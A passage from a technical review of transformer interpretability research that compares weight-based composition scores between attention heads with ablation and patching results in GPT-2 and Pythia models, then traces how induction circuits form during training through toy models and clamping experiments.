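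The result doesn't validate the links that defined the group. Freezing a head disables all its links, including those to heads outside the group and its direct route to the logits. Some of the 25 heads may also do some induction themselves. The 25 include name movers 9.6 and 9.9. On repeated random tokens, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that these two put 0.44 and 0.46 of their attention on the token that an induction head should attend to, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for the five induction heads. If so, part of the 72.9% comes from removing weak induction heads, not from cutting off the information that the strong ones need.

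Wang also tested only one of the five groups, the one whose function was already known, so we can't tell from this test whether the other four correspond to anything the model does.

### The same test in other models

Wang repeated the experiment in five more models, each time with the group that contained most of the top five induction heads. One type of random control matched the group's number of heads in each layer, and the other matched only its total. The table gives the share of the induction gain that freezing each set removed.

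| Model | Group size | Top five induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
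| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result replicates convincingly in GPT-2 medium. Intervening on its group, which contains 12% of the model's heads, removes almost all of the gain, while intervening on random sets of heads has almost no effect. The result replicates reasonably well in Pythia-160M, although the group includes only three of the model's five induction heads.

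The other three results are less informative. In GPT-Neo, random sets of heads from the same layers destroy nearly as much as the group does, and Wang presents this model as a caveat, not as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all heads, and freezing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model can do little afterwards. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of all heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control had to reuse 222 of the group's heads, which explains its 90.5%, and the 2.9% comes from heads spread differently over the layers.

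The effect of freezing the top five induction heads also varies. It removes about 60% of the gain in the smallest models but less than 5% in GPT-2 medium and large. The larger models presumably have more heads that can copy, so a list of only the top five, used to check predictions, leaves out more of the mechanism as models grow, and most of it in the larger GPT-2 models.

### Neurons as writers

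Wang's scores also cover single neurons in MLP layers, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. Ranking neurons by their scores with particular downstream heads gives a more direct test of whether the scores predict links. For each neuron in GPT-2 small, Wang summed the squared scores with the queries, keys and values of the five induction heads, then froze the highest-ranked neurons.

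| Model | Neurons frozen | Gain destroyed | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 300 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 17.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,000 | 37.1% | 5.1% | 9.2% |

Intervening on the top 1,000 neurons, 2.7% of all neurons in either model, affects copying much more than intervening on random neurons from the same layers. In GPT-2 small, this raises loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats, so the damage is fairly specific to copying. In Pythia-160M, it raises loss by 1.42 nats, so some of the effect on copying is probably general damage. The scores therefore help identify which neurons support the induction heads, but no small set of neurons is essential.

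For links between two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction the first neuron writes and the direction the second reads. Wang took the pairs in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.5 and measured how strongly their activations correlate on ordinary text. The median correlation was 0.31 in absolute value, against 0.03 for random pairs. This is one of the few results here that concern pairs, but it comes from correlations rather than interventions, and two neurons can be active together because both respond to the same earlier component.

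### Scores that also use text

Chen and colleagues report closer agreement between scores and interventions, but their scores depend on the text. For a component and a later head, they take the component's actual output at each source position and compute how much it adds to the head's attention score. The component's score for that head is the standard deviation of these additions across source positions, since adding the same amount to every source doesn't change the softmax's output. They then sum these scores over all later heads. For later MLP layers, they use the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

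To test the scores, they ran Pythia models on text and subtracted one component's output from the input of either every later attention layer or every later MLP layer. They measured how much each subtraction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss). In Pythia-6.9B, they tested 156 components. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the increase in perplexity was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP layers. Across models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it was between 0.72 and 0.96.

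These correlations are high, but they concern a component's total influence on everything after it. They don't show that the score for one writer and one reader predicts the effect of cutting that link. Size alone could also produce much of the agreement, because a component that writes a larger vector gets a higher score and tends to do more damage when removed. The scores and the damage both vary by four to five orders of magnitude, a range wide enough for size to strongly affect the correlations.

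Chen and colleagues tested individual links with their backward tracing method, which ranked the expected IOI senders near the top for the queries, keys or values that path patching had identified. When they ran it on prompts with no repeated name, heads of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the senders 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on IOI prompts, and those in layers 7 and 8 about 15 points less often. For the ten strongest components outside the circuit, the drop was at most 19 points. Layer 0 components appeared about as often on both sets of prompts, whether or not they belonged to the circuit.

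A large contribution therefore does not imply a causal role in the task. We can tell the two apart by comparing two kinds of prompt, but not from a single prompt or from the weights.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, begins with activity instead of weights. As Wang describes it, Xu groups heads that are active together, then ablates each group and compares the result with ablating matched random sets. The test resembles the one for the 30 heads above, but Xu uses text to find the groups. We therefore couldn't tell from good results with either Xu's method or that of Chen and colleagues how much the weights predict without any text.

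### High scores without an effect

A link can have a high score and no measurable effect for several reasons. The simplest is that the link depends on directions that the writing head's input seldom contains.

For a key link to change the attention pattern, the writer must also add different amounts to the scores of different sources, which depends on what it wrote at each position. Even then, if a head already puts nearly all its weight on one source, removing one of several signals that favor that source won't change its attention much.

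For value links, the reader has to attend to the position where the writer wrote its output. If the reader's attention weight there is 0.01, it passes on 1% of what the product of the two OV matrices would give with an attention weight of 1.

Backup heads cause the same kind of disagreement, but in their case the error comes from the intervention. If we compared scores with the effects of intervening on one head at a time, we would probably count the link from head 4.11 to the induction heads as a false positive.

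A narrow choice of prompts can also hide a link if the link carries information that both prompts share. On the IOI task, the prompts share most of a sentence's content apart from the names.

### Effects without a high score

An intervention can also find a dependence where the score is low. This can happen when the signal uses only a few directions, as with the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads above. It can also happen when the signal passes through an MLP layer, because the scores between heads cover only the direct route, while an experiment that lets MLP layers recompute includes effects that pass through them. The neurons that write into the induction heads suggest that such routes exist, and Yamagiwa and colleagues list the omission of MLP layers as a limitation of their method.

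A third cause is that none of these scores reflects the overall size of the writer's output. Suppose two writers have the same score of 0.05 with a reader, but one writer's OV matrix has a norm of 10 and the other's has a norm of 40. On inputs of the same length, spread evenly over all directions, the reader receives a signal four times as large from the second writer, so patching that writer will generally have a larger effect. Rankings by score and by effect would therefore differ even if every link behaved exactly as the weights suggest.

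Layer normalization changes the size again when the model runs. None of the scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared accounts for this, and Wang can fold only the fixed part of layer normalization into the weights.

### Heads that share keys and values

Most of these comparisons use GPT-2 small, where every head has its own four matrices. Many newer models use grouped-query attention. In Qwen2-0.5B, each layer has 14 heads but only two sets of keys and values, so each group of seven heads shares one W_K and one W_V.

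The Projection Kernel and the simple score use only W_K for key links, so they give all seven readers the same score. The composition score can still differ between readers, because its reader matrix W_QK includes each head's own queries. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2 by repeating the shared matrices, and left the model out of their search for hub heads because of the resulting ties. The ties also affect the Qwen2 results in the first table, where the order among seven tied pairs is arbitrary.

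An intervention can separate the seven heads by patching the keys for one and leaving them unchanged for the other six. But removing the shared keys or values altogether, as in Venkatesh's ablations, disables all seven. A fair comparison would have to treat the heads as one reader on the key and value sides and as seven on the query side.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also point out that recent models use other arrangements, including multi-query attention, where all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. They tested three models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, so we know little about how well any of these scores works in the models people now use.

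### A comparison over all pairs

None of these studies patches every pair of heads and compares the effects with the scores. Wang leaves the question of which links carry information on a given text to future work. The comparison is feasible in a small model. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links, so patching each one separately on 200 prompts would take about 5.7 million short runs.

Such a study would need ordinary text as well as IOI prompts, so that links used for other tasks could also have an effect. It should compare pairs of the same kind at the same distance, and record changes in both the reading head's attention and the logits. High-scoring links that have no effect when patched alone would need a second test that also patches the other components writing the same information.

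## When does composition between heads appear during training?

To see when composition appears, researchers save copies of a model at intervals during training. They can compute composition scores for each of these checkpoints, record its attention patterns and ablate its heads. Some have also intervened during training. Most of this work studies the induction circuit, which forms suddenly enough to be visible in the loss curve.

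### A bump in the loss

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with finding that a language model's induction heads appear during a short period of training. Loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, but during this period it briefly falls faster again, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. The bump appeared early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. A one-layer model has no earlier head whose output an induction head could read.

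Two measures change during the bump. The prefix-matching score is how much attention a head gives to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The in-context learning score is the average loss late in a text minus the average loss near its start. If the average loss is 4.0 at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means earlier text improves the model's predictions more.

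Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in a way that moved the bump in the training loss, and both the induction heads and in-context learning moved with it. Their shared timing is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, even though many things change early in training. But the measures of induction heads and in-context learning don't identify which earlier head an induction head reads from, so they can't show when the composition itself appears.

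### Five stages in a two-layer model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed K-composition scores over the course of training for a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures roughly how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss as low as it is. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling.

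| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions come close to bigram statistics, which depend only on the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | the model starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the in-context learning score drops |
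| LM5 | after 17,000 | no significant change found |

Five runs with different random seeds all went through the first four stages.

Heads 0.1 and 0.4 in the first layer become the circuit's previous-token heads, and heads 1.6 and 1.7 in the second layer become its induction heads. Judging by their K-composition scores, these heads begin to compose during LM2, at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads attend to the right tokens. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with the other first-layer heads drop.

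Attention could lag behind the composition scores because of the softmax. Suppose a text has 128 possible sources and all but the matching one have an attention score of 0. An attention score of 1 gives the matching source a weight of only 0.02, a score of 3 gives it 0.14, and a score of 6 gives it 0.76. The match can therefore grow for a long time before it shows in the attention pattern. The composition score also ignores the sizes of the two heads' matrices, so it can be high while the signal is still weak.

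The foundations of the induction circuit form before induction is measurable in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues conclude more broadly that these foundations precede any measurable change in either, but during stage LM2 some first-layer heads already attend more to the previous token, and the model already predicts common sequences better.

The researchers picked out the two previous-token heads in hindsight, by their composition scores, so the high final scores are unsurprising. The result is still informative about when the scores rose.

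They tested the model's dependence on position embeddings by setting them to zero at successive checkpoints. This made no difference to the loss until the end of LM1, and it hurt the model from then on. They report no such test for the link between the heads. Removing the previous-token heads' output from the induction heads' keys at each checkpoint would show when the induction heads begin to rely on it.

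(The paper describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token. A duplicate-token head would score well on that, whereas an induction head attends to the token after the copy. The wording may be a slip, because the model's predictions do improve in the way induction would produce. In the name "Dursley", for instance, they improve from the second mention on.)

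### Heads of different types grow apart

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer models of the same kind in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They varied each head's weights in turn slightly around their current values, held the rest of the model fixed, and measured how much the average loss rose. A large rise means the head's weights have to be set precisely.

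Early in training, all heads have similar curves. The curves then separate, and grouping the heads by curve shape gives the same groups as classifying them by what they do at the end of training. The groups are previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps in it, such as "not only … but". Among the second-layer heads, those that memorise more multigrams end with higher coefficients than those that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

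The same method can use a particular kind of text instead of the whole training set. The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, have almost equal coefficients on ordinary training text, but 1.6 has a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. This is consistent with an ablation in which the predictions that worsen most without 1.6 involve punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsen most without 1.7.

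Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also found signs of composition unrelated to induction. One attention head can predict a simple multigram of three tokens, but a longer one may need heads in both layers working together. To look for this, they generated text with a one-layer model, which can only have learned the simple patterns, and measured how much each head's weights mattered on that text.

1. Until about LM3, each head's coefficient on the generated text stays close to its coefficient on ordinary text.
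2. During LM3, the coefficient on generated text begins to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rises for the second-layer ones.
3. In LM5, it falls for the second-layer heads too, but much less.

They take this as evidence that the first-layer heads stop handling some simple patterns and instead take part in a circuit for more complex ones, and they report that other methods support this. The coefficients alone are indirect evidence, because they show which text a head's weights matter for, but not whether a second-layer head reads what a first-layer head wrote, or through which input.

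### Scores for every pair in two Pythia models

Wang computed scores for all pairs of heads at several checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Each cell in the table gives the share of pairs scoring at least two standard deviations above chance, then the share scoring at least two below.

| Model and training step | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
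| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| 16,000 | 58% / 22% | 71% / 15% | 25% / 56% |
| 64,000 | 52% / 26% | 68% / 15% | 25% / 60% |
| 143,000 (final) | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 79% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
| 4,000 | 80% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 46% / 9% |
| 143,000 (final) | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |

Within the first thousand steps, between 61% and 84% of the pairs rise above chance for K- and Q-composition, and almost none fall below it. Wang finds that scores below chance appear later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and keep growing until the end of training.

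In Pythia-160M, 7% of V-composition pairs are already below chance at step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B, only 1–2% of K- and Q-composition pairs are below chance at step 4,000, so most of the change happens later. We can't say when, because the public files for step 16,000 mistakenly contain the final weights and the next checkpoint in Wang's table is step 128,000.

The early rise can't come mainly from specific circuits. In Pythia-160M, 61% of the pairs is about 5,800 pairs, far more than any explanation of the model's behaviour at that point in training would need. A more likely cause is structure that nearly all heads share, such as a common use of the token embeddings' directions.

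In Pythia-2.8B, 56% of head pairs have V-composition scores above chance at step 1,000 and none are below. By the end of training, 50% are below chance. The low V-composition scores in finished models are therefore not built into the architecture. Later training separates what heads write from what later heads' values read, but the trajectory doesn't show why.

Shares of pairs are also an imperfect way to follow one model through training, because the z-score depends on how concentrated each head's strength is, and this can change. Part of the movement in the table may come from changes in the spread of the chance distribution rather than in the overlap between heads.

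Wang's interventions all use fully trained models, so the trajectories show when the weights begin to allow connections between heads, but not when the model begins to use any of them.

### Why learning stalls and then speeds up

An induction head's matching is useful only if an earlier head has written which token came before, and that record is useful for induction only if a later head matches against it. In the token-matching matrix, the induction head's W_QK multiplies the previous-token head's W_OV, so the gradient for each is proportional to the relevant part of the other. While both are small, both change slowly.

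Singh and colleagues capture this in a toy model with three parts, which extends an earlier model with two. Their parts are vectors, but single numbers a, b and c show the same behaviour. We can think of a as the previous-token head's record, b as the induction head's matching and c as its copying. The target for their product is 1, and the loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate

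da/dt = bc (1 − abc)

and changes b and c in the same way, with the other two parts in front of the bracket. Suppose that all three start at 0.1.

1. The product abc is 0.001, so nearly the whole error remains.
2. The rate for a is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.01, because both of the other parts are small.
3. As b and c grow, a grows faster, and this in turn speeds up b and c.
4. When abc approaches 1, the bracket goes to zero and learning stops.

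If we fix c at its final value of 1 from the start, the initial rate for a is about 0.1. If we fix both b and c at 1, the initial rate is 0.9. Solving the equations for all three cases gives the following times, in units of training time.

| What we fix from the start | Loss down 10% | Loss down 50% | Loss down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| c | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| b and c | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

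With nothing fixed, the loss hardly moves for three-quarters of the time and then falls quickly. With b and c fixed, it falls fastest at the beginning. The length of the initial plateau also depends on the starting values. If all three parts start at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the time needed to halve the loss rises from 8.7 to 18.7. With b and c fixed, that time is 0.35 whether a starts at 0.1 or 0.05.

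The plateau comes from a saddle point. When all three parts are zero, no small change to any one of them reduces the loss, although the loss is far from its minimum.

The toy model leaves out the softmax. It also assumes that no part is useful without the others, which isn't quite true in a language model. Hoogland and colleagues' model splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux", and predicting "ux" after "in" is much easier if the model also uses the "L" before it. A previous-token head can help predict such sequences before any induction head exists. This may be why previous-token attention begins to rise in LM2, and this early rise would give the induction circuit a head start that the toy model lacks.

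### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues tested this account in a real network by holding some of its activations fixed throughout training, a method they call clamping. They supplied a part in its finished form from the first step, rather than removing a part from a trained model, and measured how the remaining parts learned.

Their transformers have two attention-only layers. Each sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second picture and its label, and then another picture from one of the two classes. The model has to give the last picture's label. By default there are 50 classes of character and 5 labels, and the researchers assign labels at random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. It has to find the earlier picture of the same class and copy the label after it, as an induction head does.

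In normal training, the model first plateaus at about 50% accuracy. It has learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one is correct. The loss then drops suddenly, and the model becomes right 99.99% of the time. It also handles characters and pairs of labels that it never saw in training.

For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one induction head active, since this is the smallest circuit that still shows the sudden drop.

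| Parts supplied in finished form | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| none | previous-token head, matching, copying | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| the previous-token attention pattern | what that head writes, matching, copying | much the same shape |
| the previous-token head's whole output | matching, copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
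| copying | previous-token head, matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| the previous-token head's output and copying | matching | close to a smooth decline |
| the previous-token head's output and matching | copying | smooth decline |

As in the toy model, the curve has a plateau whenever two or more parts still have to develop together, and is smooth or nearly smooth when only one remains. Researchers had generally thought of the circuit as a previous-token head plus matching, and took copying for granted. These experiments show that copying is a third part that has to develop and can delay the other two.

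Clamping gives causal evidence about learning, which scores at checkpoints can't provide, but it doesn't reproduce normal training. The supplied previous-token pattern was perfect, and when the researchers supplied the first layer's output, they kept it separate from the rest of the stream. In an ordinary network, the second layer has to learn to tell the two apart.

### Spare heads during training

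When all eight second-layer heads are active, several of them become induction heads. Singh and colleagues found that removing any one second-layer head from the finished model had almost no effect, except for head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1%. Keeping only head 3 gave about 98% accuracy, as did keeping only the other seven. A test that removes one head at a time would therefore miss heads that can nearly solve the task together.

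The researchers then retrained the model from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task alone, but the sudden drop came later than with all eight, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for the final result. Head 3 was the fastest alone and the strongest in the full model, but the other heads ranked differently in the two settings. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest alone, possibly because head 3 helped it in the full model.

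The first layer had three previous-token heads, and each one alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. Composition here connected groups of heads, as in the larger models discussed earlier, even though there was no dropout or other pressure towards redundancy. Some of the induction heads' values also came from other first-layer heads, so V-composition developed alongside K-composition.

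Ablations at successive checkpoints show that the first-layer heads at first helped the prediction directly and later helped it only through the second layer. Earlier in training, their direct route to the output reduced the loss. In the finished model, removing that route lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A composition score for the same heads couldn't show this shift, because it doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on the direct route.

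### What the training data change

Increasing the number of character classes or the number of labels delays the sudden drop. The two delays look alike in the full loss curve, but clamping shows that they affect different steps. More classes make matching take longer to learn but not copying, while more labels make copying take much longer and leave matching about the same. This makes sense, since more classes require a finer comparison between queries and keys, and more labels require the head to pass on a more precise identity.

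Singh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, because the vocabulary plays the role of the labels. A language model's training text also contains many patterns besides repetition, so the size of any delay is hard to predict from a task with five labels.

Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) also studies how an induction circuit forms in a classification task. It uses progress measures, which are quantities computed from a model's activations during training that show what rises together with performance. Singh and colleagues found a different set of three parts by clamping, and argue that progress measures alone wouldn't have revealed them.

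Simpler solutions to a task can delay the circuit too. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with different probabilities in every sequence. The model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. For example, to predict the next token after A B A B A A B A, it has to estimate from the earlier tokens how often A is followed by A and how often by B.

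- Counting tokens gives A 5 times out of 8, so the model would predict A.
- Counting only what followed an earlier A gives B 3 times out of 4, so the model would predict B.

The models that Edelman and colleagues trained began with uniform predictions, then learned to count tokens, and then changed rapidly to counting which tokens follow the current one. This last method predicts better, but it requires a version of the induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token. Learning it successfully depended on the interaction between the layers. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the simpler method delays the better one. The toy model suggests one way this could happen. Counting tokens removes part of the error, which leaves less error to drive the learning of all the parts.

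In-context learning can also fade if training continues for long enough. Singh and colleagues report this from their earlier work (2023), in settings where the model had more than one way to solve the task. Their clamping experiments can't show the fading, because with random labels the model can only solve the task by reading the sequence. Singh and colleagues leave the cause open. Computing K-composition scores during a run where the ability fades would show whether the link between the two heads weakens in the weights. Ablating the previous-token heads at the same checkpoints would show whether the model had already stopped relying on that link.
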